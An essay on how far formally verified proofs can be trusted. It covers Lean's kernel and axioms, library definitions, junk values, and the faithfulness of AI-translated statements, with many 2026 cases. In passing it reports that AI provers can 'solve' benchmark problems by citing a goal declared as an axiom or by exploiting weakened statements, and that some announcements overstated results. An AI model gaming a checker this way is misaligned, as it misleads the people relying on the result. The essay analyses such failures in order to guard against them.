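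In *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, Carneiro (2026) shows that there is little room to justify Lean from something weaker. He takes a small part of Lean's type theory, with only two of the universes above the propositions and none of the usual three axioms, and adds the assumption that every proposition is true or false. The resulting theory proves that ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, is consistent.

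Suppose ZF could prove the fragment consistent. If ZF contained a contradiction, the fragment could verify it step by step. But the fragment also proves that ZF has no contradiction, so the fragment would be inconsistent too. Therefore, if the fragment is consistent, so is ZF, and ZF can carry out this argument. ZF would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out unless ZF is inconsistent. Any consistency proof for Lean therefore has to assume more than ZF, and anyone who doubts that assumption will need a further one to justify it.

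This leaves very little practical risk. With verification, readers trust a short assumption that set theorists have studied for decades instead of thousands of lines of recent code, and none of the 2026 bugs came from the set theory.

### How solver-based tools compare

Tools such as Dafny and Verus depend on a solver's report that no counterexample exists, so the equivalent of a soundness bug is a counterexample that the solver misses. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii explain why such bugs are hard to test for. They tested Alive2, a solver-based tool that checks whether a compiler has preserved a function's behaviour while optimizing it. False alarms are easy to find because people can examine each error that Alive2 reports. Missed alarms are harder to find because testers need pairs of functions that behave differently, and a good compiler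 produces few of them. Regehr and Livinskii therefore generated random functions, altered each one slightly and ran both versions, keeping only the pairs that gave different results.

Such bugs occur in the solvers themselves. The company TBTL found one in cvc5 while testing its own verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in the code for finite-field arithmetic. The bug, which TBTL fixed, could have invalidated verification results that relied on that code.

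Kernels and solvers have both had soundness bugs, and these cases do not show which has more per line of code. But a solver has far more lines, and its bugs are harder to recover from. When Lean's developers repair the kernel, anyone can recheck the stored proofs with the new version, or with nanoda, and find out which ones still pass. A solver that reports only "no counterexample" leaves no proof to recheck, so the tool has to repeat the whole search with a repaired or different solver. The new search may run out of time even if the program is correct.

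## Definitions and library results behind a statement

Even with a perfect checker, a theorem depends on the library it builds on. Mathlib has 2.3 million lines of code, according to Buzzard in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. Anyone relying on a particular theorem can ignore most of that code.

### Which parts need trust

As Pollack argued, a reader has to check every definition that a formal statement uses, directly or through other definitions. A mistake in any of them changes what the theorem means. Guu (2026) gives a toy example in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*. Suppose a library defines `IsPrime` so that it covers only the primes above 3. Lean will then accept a proof that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who assumes that `IsPrime` covers all primes will believe the result holds for all of them, but it is false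 for 2 and 3. The kernel can't catch this mistake because it doesn't check whether a definition matches the usual meaning of its name.

Proved lemmas and definitions that appear only inside the proof need no such trust, because the kernel has checked them. In Lean, for example, 1/0 equals 0. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) explains that this convention can't compromise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the theorem's statement involves only addition, powers and inequality. The proof may use division, but the meaning of its conclusion doesn't depend on how division is defined.

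A lemma assumed without proof has to be trusted. Someone has to check that the lemma is true and that the formal version states it correctly.

### A statement that zero makes false

In Xena, Buzzard gives a two-line definition named `FermatsLastTheorem`, whose content is this formula:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This statement is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean's definition of the natural numbers is fine and follows a common convention, but whoever wrote the formula had a different one in mind. Requiring a and b to be positive makes the statement true.

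Mathlib has its own statement of the theorem, which mathematicians can compare with the one Anthropic proved. Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*, note that it unfolds to four lines of definitions.

Buzzard's misstatement compiles because Lean lets users define false statements. But nobody could prove it, so the first person to try would find the mistake. Mistakes are more dangerous when they leave a statement that is true but weaker than the author intended.

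A formal statement may not mean what its name or appearance suggests. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is easy to write something complicated and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis` when it isn't the Riemann hypothesis. Users can also replace Lean's standard natural numbers, or the operations on them, and then prove something that looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem on the screen.

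### Conventional values

Every function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type. Where ordinary mathematics leaves a function undefined, the library assigns a conventional value, which Lean users often call a junk value. Division by zero gives 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) calls this truncated subtraction. Subtracting 3 means stepping down three times, and a step down from 0 gives 0 by convention.

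These conventions don't lead to contradictions. For example, Lean's theorem that n/n = 1 applies only when n is positive, so it doesn't conflict with 0/0 = 0. The conventions exist for convenience. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* recounts that earlier versions of Lean required a proof that the denominator was not zero for every division. Users then had trouble replacing a denominator with an equal expression, because the attached proof was about the old one.

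These functions are dangerous when the statement itself uses them, as in the altered Goldbach conjecture that Karazoupis submitted to six kernel checks. The intended claim is that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes, p + q = n. The altered version in effect requires (p + q) − n = 0. For ordinary integers the two conditions are equivalent. With subtraction that stops at 0, the second holds whenever p + q is at most n, so the primes 3 and 3 work for every n. When n is 20, for example, Lean computes 6 − 20 = 0, so the condition holds. Karazoupis checked 999,998 values of n, and 3 + 3 equalled n only when n was 6.

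Karazoupis built this statement to mislead, so it shows what can happen but not how often. Clason and colleagues describe an honest mistake of the same kind. Their library, AutoIP, covers inverse problems, where the goal is to recover a cause from noisy measurements of its effects. People wrote the informal statements and AI agents wrote the Lean code. According to one lemma, if a subspace U has finite dimension and a subspace V has a larger dimension, then V contains a nonzero vector perpendicular to everything in U.

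The agents measured dimension with a Mathlib function that returns a natural number. No natural number represents infinity, so the function returns 0 for an infinite-dimensional space. If V is infinite-dimensional, the condition "dim U < dim V" becomes "dim U < 0", which never holds. The formal lemma was true and Lean accepted its proof, but the lemma didn't cover infinite-dimensional V. The repaired version uses a notion of dimension that can be infinite.

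It is hard to tell how common such mistakes are. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports the results of automatic checks on 13 versions of five problem collections used to test AI provers. Across 10,318 problems, the checks produced 1,518 warnings about possible division by zero and 796 about natural-number subtraction. Many of these are false alarms, because the checks issue a warning whenever they can't rule a problem out, and many are duplicates, because the versions overlap. On one collection, using a language model to review the warnings cut the total from 427 to 277 without discarding any that people had confirmed. Even so, these functions evidently appear often in formal statements.

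Some developers tell their AI systems to avoid subtracting and dividing natural numbers. The prompt for *Hilbert* (2025), a system that builds Lean proofs, forbids both operations in intermediate steps unless the theorem requires them. This keeps the system from getting stuck on their unusual behavior in Lean. It can't make a result more faithful, because the prompt doesn't change the theorem's statement.

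Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis shows how a careful author deals with the problem. The hypothesis is that the zeta function equals zero only at the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points with real part 1/2. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, because it grows without limit nearby, but a function in Lean must have a value there. If that value were 0, s = 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would be false only because of the value chosen. Mathlib's statement therefore excludes s = 1. The value Mathlib assigns is not 0, so the exclusion makes no logical difference, but it saves readers from looking up the value. According to the Lean community's guidelines, Mathlib's maintainers checked this statement and the one for Fermat's Last Theorem.

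Clason and colleagues point out that to read a statement correctly, a reviewer must know the conventional value of every function in it, meaning the value assigned where the function would otherwise be undefined. They now try to define each new function only where it makes sense, and they add hypotheses that rule out Mathlib's conventional values. This makes the proofs longer, but the extra length matters little when AI agents write them, so one of the main reasons for having conventional values is now weaker.

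### How much there is to read

In July 2026 a colleague sent Buzzard an AI-generated counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Grothendieck's, with a 1,076-line Lean file. Buzzard needed less than five minutes to confirm that the proof compiled and that the statement was the right one. The check was quick because the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, whose definitions human experts had already reviewed.

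Much of modern mathematics isn't in Mathlib yet. When Buzzard wrote in November, someone had proposed adding a statement of the Hodge conjecture to Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures. The statement alone, without a proof, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

The classification of finite simple groups is a larger example. A group is, roughly, a collection of symmetries, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced that the company's AI agents had written a Lean proof of the classification in 24 days. The original proof took up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues count 43.1 million lines and 2.05 million declarations in the formal proof.

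The statement is in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write and maintain, following roadmaps that people have reviewed. Buzzard found that the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. That is roughly one line of definitions for every 7,700 lines of proof, so auditing the theorem by reading only the definitions saves an enormous amount of work. But an auditor must still read 5,600 lines about some of the most complicated objects in algebra. AI agents review the definitions in Tau Ceti, but Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 simple groups that belong to no infinite family.

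The Lean Language Reference recommends that whoever writes a trusted statement should trust or check everything the file imports, not only the 5,600 lines, because imported code can change the notation and therefore how Lean interprets the text. The 5,600 lines are enough for someone who reads the statement in the raw form that reaches the kernel, which some external checkers can print without using the custom notation.

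A short formal statement can depend on definitions that take a long time to check. Guu formalized a version of monstrous moonshine, which connects the Monster, the largest sporadic group, with the j-invariant, a function used to classify elliptic curves. The theorem takes only a few lines. It concerns an algebraic object called V♮, whose symmetry group is the Monster and whose "graded character" is the j-invariant minus 744. To know that the formal version means this, a reader has to check how the code defines V♮, its symmetries, the j-invariant and the Monster, and these definitions are spread across two repositories that are too large to inspect quickly. The repositories represented one of the central objects, the Griess algebra, in different coordinates, so Guu had to prove that the two versions matched before combining the results.

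Guu warns that a review of one version of a library does not cover the next, because an update can change a definition while every proof still compiles. Developers who keep building on unreviewed definitions accumulate what Guu calls semantic debt. AutoIP has a good way to limit this. Each review record includes a digital fingerprint of the formal statement and every definition it uses. If any of these changes, the record expires and someone has to read the statement again, but a change to a proof leaves the record valid.

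Guu's warning comes close to claiming that the risks outside the checker are growing in absolute terms. More theorems do now rest on definitions that no expert has read, but that is because AI has made formal proofs easier to produce, and it would be happening even if nobody had improved the kernel.

### Whether a successful proof supports its definitions

Buzzard thinks "by far the strongest evidence" for Axiom's statement of the classification is that Axiom's code proves it. He is partly right, though the argument sounds circular.

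The classification of finite simple groups is the theorem that every finite simple group appears on a list of 18 infinite families and 26 sporadic groups. If the code meant to define the Monster defined some other group by mistake, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The formal statement would then be false, because the Monster is a finite simple group, and nobody could prove it without exploiting a soundness bug. A successful proof is therefore strong evidence that no entry is missing.

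A checked proof is much weaker evidence against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove than against mistakes that make it false. A theorem that every simple group is on a list stays true if the list has extra entries. If the definition of one family also included some groups that aren't simple, the proof would still work. If it included every finite group, the theorem would be trivial. Too narrow a definition of "simple group" would also make the theorem easier to prove, because there would be fewer groups to classify.

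In other theorems too, a wrong definition tends to block the proof when it makes the theorem stronger, either by extending it to more cases or by strengthening its conclusion. When it makes the theorem weaker, the proof still works and may become very easy, as with Karazoupis's version of Goldbach.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two AI provers on 20 problems whose formal statements were impossible to prove as written, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Weak statements, by contrast, made problems easier to solve. In the ProofNet collection, the provers' success rates fell on versions that people had strengthened to match the original problems. The first experiment is small, but the direction is what one would expect.

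The length of the classification's proof is some reassurance that a faulty definition did not make the theorem trivial, since Axiom's agents followed the published argument and a trivial theorem would not have needed so much work. But the proof would be almost as long if the statement contained a smaller mistake, such as one extra group. The agents might also have missed a shortcut, because they were following a plan and had little reason to look for one.

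AutoIP provides a clear case in which a successful proof told people very little. The theorem in question came from a standard textbook and from Clason's own lecture notes. It concerns methods that reconstruct an unknown x from noisy data, where the noise is at most δ. Roughly, the hypothesis is that there are fixed numbers ν and c such that the method's worst error is at most

c · δ^(ν/(ν+1)) · ρ^(1/(ν+1))

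for every ρ > 0 and every x in a set whose size depends on ρ. The conclusion is that the error disappears as the noise does.

The formalization was faithful and the proof was correct. But x = 0 belongs to the set for every ρ, and c cannot depend on ρ, so the permitted error shrinks to 0 as ρ does. Any method that satisfies the hypothesis must therefore return exactly 0 whenever the data are no larger than the noise. Tikhonov regularization, one of the most common methods, returns exactly 0 only when the data are 0, so in AutoIP's setup it satisfies the hypothesis only in a trivial case. The lecture notes had used the theorem to prove that such methods converge, which is true but doesn't follow from this theorem.

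Lean accepted the theorem because a hypothesis that almost nothing satisfies makes a theorem easier to prove. Nobody noticed the problem until Clason and colleagues required their agents to give a nontrivial example satisfying the hypothesis.

Theorems that connect a definition with something else are better evidence that the definition is right. The moonshine theorem, for example, identifies the Monster with the symmetries of V♮. If the code defined the Monster as the wrong group, the theorem would hold only if V♮ or its symmetries were also defined wrongly, in exactly the matching way.

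*A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) allows more tests of this kind. Höhn constructed 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and eight infinite families in Lean, and proved that each group is simple and how many elements it has. The number of elements is a good test because few mistakes would produce a group of exactly the right size. But two of the families contain different groups of equal size, so Höhn also had to count certain classes of elements to tell them apart. A proof that Höhn's groups match Tau Ceti's would be better evidence than either library provides alone, though it would not cover the Monster, which is not among Höhn's 15.

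### Results that a theorem assumes

Mathematicians often rely on earlier theorems that nobody has formalized yet. In Lean they can do this in two ways. Suppose that `build` turns a proof of a deep theorem into a counterexample to some conjecture:

```
axiom deep : DeepTheorem

theorem first : Counterexample := build deep

theorem second (h : DeepTheorem) : Counterexample := build h
```

The author declares the deep theorem as an axiom in `first` and takes it as a hypothesis in `second`, where `h` stands for a proof that someone may supply later. Both theorems establish the counterexample only if the deep theorem is true.

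The command `#print axioms` follows a proof back through everything it uses and lists the axioms it finds. The list includes `deep` for `first` but correctly omits it for `second`, because `second` is a complete proof that the deep theorem implies the counterexample. The deep theorem is an assumption in the statement of `second`, so a reader has to find it there. This can be difficult when the assumption is inside a definition that the statement uses.

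The listing is still worth running. It shows custom axioms, unfinished proofs, and where a proof relied on compiled code instead of the kernel, since each such computation adds an axiom with `_native` in its name. It can also catch a serious mistake in test problems. If a problem file declares its goal as an axiom, an AI prover can "solve" the problem by citing that axiom. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recorded 199 faulty uses of axioms or unfinished proofs in ProverBench, which has 325 problems.

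In early versions of the moonshine library in *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026), the main theorem had a hypothesis of this sort, that two descriptions of the Monster agree. The developers later removed the hypothesis by using a proof of it from Axiom's library. The final theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, but a reader could not tell from the list of axioms alone that the hypothesis was gone.

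A better-known example began in May 2026, when OpenAI announced an AI-generated counterexample to Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Within days, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) reported a Lean proof of 33,087 lines. The proof assumed two textbook theorems from number theory and group theory that nobody had added to Mathlib. The company's AI prover had started with about 30 such assumptions. Buzzard describes the result as a proof that deep number theory implies the counterexample.

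The kernel could check everything except the two assumptions, so people had to compare those with the textbooks. In the first round, Buzzard found that the formal versions were wrong, and the AI prover corrected them in the second. A mistake in an assumed theorem can be much worse than one in a proved lemma. One assumption, the Golod–Shafarevich inequality, states that d² < 4r for every nontrivial finite group of a certain kind, where d is the number of generators the group needs and r measures the relations between them. Suppose a formal version left out "nontrivial" (Buzzard did not report this slip). It would then cover the group with a single element, for which d and r are both 0, and imply that 0 < 0. Lean can prove anything from that assumption. If the same slip occurred in a lemma that needed a proof, the proof would fail and someone would notice.

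On June 26 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalization, which the company's Sol model had written under his direction. It assumes nothing beyond Lean's axioms and has 1.2 million lines, about 36 times as many as the conditional version. The two programs took different routes, so the difference in length only roughly indicates how much mathematics a couple of assumptions can replace.

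Sometimes a theorem's assumption turns out to be false. Many results in computer science show that a problem has no fast algorithm if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, which says that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true, takes exponential time to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a proof that Lean has checked, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The theorems that assumed it are still correct, and a checker that accepted formal versions of them would still accept them, but they are no longer a reason to believe that the problems are hard. Some of the problems may still be hard, but showing this will take other arguments.

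This episode is also a reason to prefer hypotheses to axioms. A theorem that takes the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a hypothesis is now useless but harmless. If a library had declared it as an axiom, anyone could combine that axiom with the refutation to prove `False`, and from that every other theorem in the library.

### Contracts for outside code

Programs verified with Dafny or Verus also depend on results that nobody has proved. They usually call library code that the tool can't analyse, for example to read a file. The programmer writes a specification for that code, called a contract, and has the tool assume that the code satisfies it. The programmer can do this with the attribute `external_body` in Verus or by marking a method with `{:extern}` in Dafny.

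A wrong contract can do the same damage as a wrong axiom. For example, an outside function might return the position of the smallest number in a list, with a contract that guarantees the position is at least 0 and less than the length of the list. No such position exists if the list is empty. If the contract doesn't require a nonempty list, the verifier can derive a contradiction from a call on an empty one and will approve whatever the program does next. The programmer can fix this by adding the requirement.

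Dafny's `audit` command lists assumptions like these, much as Lean lists axioms. Programmers can also run the outside code to see whether it satisfies its contract, an option Lean users lack when they assume a deep theorem. In this example, a test with an empty list would probably reveal the mistake, though a few tests with ordinary lists would not.

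## From an informal claim to a formal statement

Even if every definition in a library is correct, an author can combine them into the wrong statement, as in Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### What makes a statement faithful

A formal statement is faithful if it means what the informal claim means. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* point out that a statement can be well-formed without being provable, and provable without being faithful.

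A formal statement is too weak if it follows from the informal claim but does not imply that claim. For example, the AutoIP lemma that left out infinite-dimensional spaces was too weak.

A vacuous statement is an extreme case, in which nothing can meet the conditions. Suppose a programmer specifies a function that finds the largest entry of a nonempty list whose entries are distinct, and writes the distinctness condition as "the entries at positions i and j differ for all i and j". The programmer has left out "when i ≠ j", so the condition also requires each entry to differ from itself. No nonempty list meets it, so the specification is provable for any function, including one that always returns 7.

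A formal statement can also make a different claim from the informal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, imagine an AI that has to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but translates "there are infinitely many prime numbers" instead. Lean would accept a proof of the wrong statement. This mistake is harmless to someone who only wants to know whether the original claim is true, because every prime except 2 is odd, so infinitely many primes imply infinitely many odd numbers. The reverse mistake would be serious, because a proof that there are infinitely many odd numbers doesn't show that there are infinitely many primes.

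Someone who wants to rely on a claim can accept a stronger formal statement, as long as that statement has a proof.

### Repairing a sorting specification

Everyone knows what it means to sort a list of numbers, but it takes several attempts to write it down. The obvious requirement is that the output be in order:

```
∀ l : List ℕ, List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sort l)
```

In words, for every list `l` of natural numbers, no entry of `sort l` is larger than an entry that comes after it. A function that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no entries to be out of order.

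The table adds one requirement at a time and gives a wrong function that still passes, with its output for the list 3, 1, 1.

| Requirement added | Function that still passes | Output for 3, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return the empty list | (empty) |
| It is as long as the input | Return that many zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| Each of its entries occurs in the input | Repeat the smallest entry | 1, 1, 1 |
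| Each input entry occurs in it | Keep one copy of each value, then fill up with the largest | 1, 3, 3 |
| Each value occurs equally often in both | Only a correct sort | 1, 1, 3 |

The last requirement makes the output a rearrangement of the input. It implies the three requirements before it, so the author can delete those and keep two clauses:

```
∀ l : List ℕ,
  List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sort l) ∧ List.Perm (sort l) l
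```

This leaves exactly one acceptable output for each list. The smallest entry has to come first, then the smallest of the rest, and so on. If the specification used `<` instead of `≤`, it would be too strong, because no function can put 1, 1 in strictly increasing order.

Even the repaired specification may not cover everything the author wants. It sets no limit on running time, so a function that tries every ordering until it finds a sorted one would pass, although a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion orderings. If the author adapts the specification to sort a payroll by surname, two employees called Smith can come out in either order. Nothing in the specification shows whether the author is happy with that or wants them to keep their original order, which would require another clause.

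### Why no checker can certify faithfulness

Pollack points out that no machine can compare a formal statement with an informal one. This applies to every checker, because a checker can only compare formal objects, and the informal statement is an English sentence or what a programmer had in mind.

Someone could write a second formal version of the claim and have Lean check a proof that the two are equivalent. This is worth doing, especially if two people write the versions separately, since they are unlikely to make the same slip. But the proof only shows that the two formal statements agree, and both people may have misunderstood the claim in the same way. Translating the formal statement back into English does not avoid the problem either, because, as Bastounis and colleagues note, somebody still has to check the back-translation and compare it with the original.

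None of this stops people from judging whether a statement is faithful, and they often do it quickly and well.

### An argument that no AI can translate everything

A checker can't certify translations, and in October 2026 Bastounis and colleagues argued that no AI can get them right in general, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is harder than any problem in the arithmetical hierarchy. This hierarchy ranks questions about natural numbers by how many times they alternate between "there is" and "for every". Even its first level includes the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops and which no program can solve.

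Their example is a passage from an imaginary textbook. The author picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the least natural number for which the equation

p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to x₉. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if there is some n for which the equation has no solution. If there is no such n, the passage is about a number that doesn't exist, and Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must refuse to translate it. So the translator has to find out whether such an n exists.

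To show how hard that is, they turn it into a question about programs. They use a theorem behind the solution of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a method of deciding whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. For any program, the theorem gives a polynomial p such that the equation above has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. The textbook's n then exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.

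Suppose the translator had an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that always gives the right answer. The translator could ask about input 0, then 1, then 2, and stop as soon as it found an input on which the program runs forever. But if the program halts on every input, the search never ends. No cleverer use of the oracle helps, because the question is on the second level of the hierarchy. Bastounis and colleagues construct similar passages on every higher level by giving n a more complicated definition, with more alternations between "there is" and "for every". A translator that handled all of them would have to solve problems of unlimited difficulty.

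The argument rests on standard mathematical results and seems correct, but its practical implications depend on demanding assumptions. The translator must always return either a faithful translation or a verdict that the passage can't be translated. It must never be wrong, and it must handle every polynomial on every level.

A translator that sometimes answers "I can't tell" is not affected, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy one would often have to give that answer. A translator could also add the missing condition to the statement: "if such an n exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1". That isn't quite what the author wrote, but a reader can see the condition, and a careful human translator would probably add it too or ask the author.

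The result also concerns only the worst case, not how hard a particular passage is or how often hard ones turn up. Similarly, no program can decide in general which statements have a proof in Lean, yet AI systems prove difficult theorems in Lean. Textbook authors mostly define things that they have shown to exist, or whose existence a reader can check in a line, such as the smallest prime factor of a number greater than 1. The result therefore rules out a perfect universal translator but has little bearing on whether someone can translate one ordinary theorem correctly. The paper does not seem to have received a published reply by early December 2026.

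Its practical warning is better founded. Suppose the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, and an AI keeps revising a translation until Lean accepts it. The equation has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so the textbook's n does not exist. But Mathlib's function for the least member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity, even though this n is a value Mathlib assigns by convention and not a number the textbook defines.

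In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 ordinary textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 declarations that Lean accepted. The project had checked its translations for faithfulness, mostly with other AI models. Bastounis and colleagues quote comments from Lean users who then looked at the results. Jack McCarthy examined a book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalized, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved exactly what was already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. These are forum comments about individual books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole project. But they concern everyday translation rather than exotic polynomials, which makes them a better reason for caution than the impossibility result.

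### When the informal question has several readings

Often the formal statement is a fair translation of a question whose exact meaning was never settled. Paul Erdős, for example, posed hundreds of problems, sometimes in several versions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on erdosproblems.com.

Problem 124 is about writing numbers as sums of powers. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the question is whether every sufficiently large number can be written as a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7. The general question allows any bases d of at least 3 for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. These three bases qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem changes depending on whether 1, the zeroth power of every base, counts as a power.

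In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, proved in Lean the version in which 1 counts. The news first circulated as the solution of a problem that had been open for almost 30 years. The proof turned out to be very short. List the powers of all the bases in increasing order, with a separate 1 for each base:

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, …

Each entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it. For instance, the entries before 16 add up to 26. If a list has this property, every natural number is a sum of some of its entries. The property holds for any allowed bases. If the next entry is x, the powers of a base d that are already on the list add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the sum over all the bases is at least x − 1.

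Without the 1s, the list for these bases begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and the argument fails because 1, 2, 5 and 6 cannot be formed. All sufficiently large numbers might still be reachable, but this is much harder to prove. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed that version in 1996, with the extra condition that the bases have no common factor, and proved it for 3, 4 and 7. Aristotle's proof does not cover that version. It would be unfair to call the Lean statement a mistake, since Erdős's later wording leaves some doubt about which version he meant, but it was a mistake to announce the easier version as if it were the harder one.

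Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on this problem and later directed the full formalization of the unit-distance counterexample, writes the final formal statement by hand. The AI then can't substitute an easier statement, and the person who announces the result has to think about exactly what it is. Writing the statement by hand won't help if the source is ambiguous and the person doesn't notice.

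Tsoukalas and colleagues ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. They gave an AI agent all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's open collection, and it resolved nine. According to Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the nine statements belonged to seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously solved only four. For Problem 12 it settled two of three parts, and for Problem 138 only a variant. For Problem 26, one of the four, it disproved a weaker variant of the conjecture, which is a stronger result than disproving the original.

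The answer to Problem 741 depends on the meaning of "density", which is roughly the share of the natural numbers that belong to a set. As you count higher, that share may settle on a single value, the exact density. If it keeps fluctuating, mathematicians distinguish an upper and a lower density, the highest and lowest levels it keeps coming back to. The agent disproved the conjecture for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the version for lower density remained open. Lean could check the two proofs but not which kind of density Erdős had intended.

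A formal statement can match a problem's official wording perfectly and still miss the question that experts care about, if the official wording misses it too. The Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, is whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", meaning produce infinite speeds. When OpenAI solved it in September 2026, its model used an external force that it had constructed for the purpose. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the official statement from 2000 explicitly allows such a force, but that most experts had been thinking about a fluid without one. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could not work without the force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no external force, which Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity,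 unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*

### How one benchmark vetted its statements

The research group Epoch AI faced these problems when it built FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. An AI system can solve a conjecture by either proving or disproving it in Lean, which makes faithful statements more important than usual. A statement that is too weak may be easy to prove, and one that is too strong may be easy to disprove. If the benchmark included Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, a system could easily earn a point by disproving it.

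Bloom chose the problems from his own website. Where a problem contained several possible questions, as Problem 138 does, he picked the one that seemed closest to the problem's spirit, usually the hardest. This rule is sensible because it makes a system less likely to get credit for an easy reading.

Fifty of the 68 formal statements came from Formal Conjectures, whose contributors had already written them. When the collection had several statements for one problem, Bloom chose the one that best represented the problem. For the other 18, Epoch AI used autoformalization, and Bloom compared each result with the original problem.

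One problem, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, had to be restated because a system cannot prove or disprove a question. The problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each possible answer.

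The comparator then checks that a submitted proof is for exactly the trusted statement. This prevents a system from swapping in an easier statement or redefining one of the terms. Whether the trusted statement is faithful to the informal claim depends on Bloom and the contributors to Formal Conjectures.

Bloom is about as well qualified for this as anyone, though one expert can still miss a mistake. The first results are mildly reassuring. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems $300 per problem, and the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). The other four solved none. If many of the statements had accidentally been trivially true or false, these systems would probably have settled more of them. Subtler mistakes could have survived, and they matter more as systems improve. By October 29, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the problems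 had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's October release. Somebody can now check whether each of these proofs answers the question Erdős asked, which is easier than checking all 68 statements in advance.

### What the Lean code beside a paper proves

Carefully vetting a statement does not help readers who assume the code proves a different one. The Lean code that comes with a research paper may cover only some of its theorems and lemmas. Buzzard writes in Xena that 290 of the results in OpenAI's October 2026 release come with Lean code, and that in about 38 of these, roughly one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

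OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. It had only published some Lean code alongside each of these papers, and Buzzard's impression is that it decided to release everything while some formalizations were unfinished. One of the papers claims to prove every case of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that has been open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers that result impressive in itself, but it is not the conjecture. A reader who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have believed that Lean had checked all of it.

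For the other 250 or so results, people still have to compare the formal statement with the paper. Buzzard has no reason to expect these comparisons to turn up problems, but he notes that nobody has done them yet for many of the papers.

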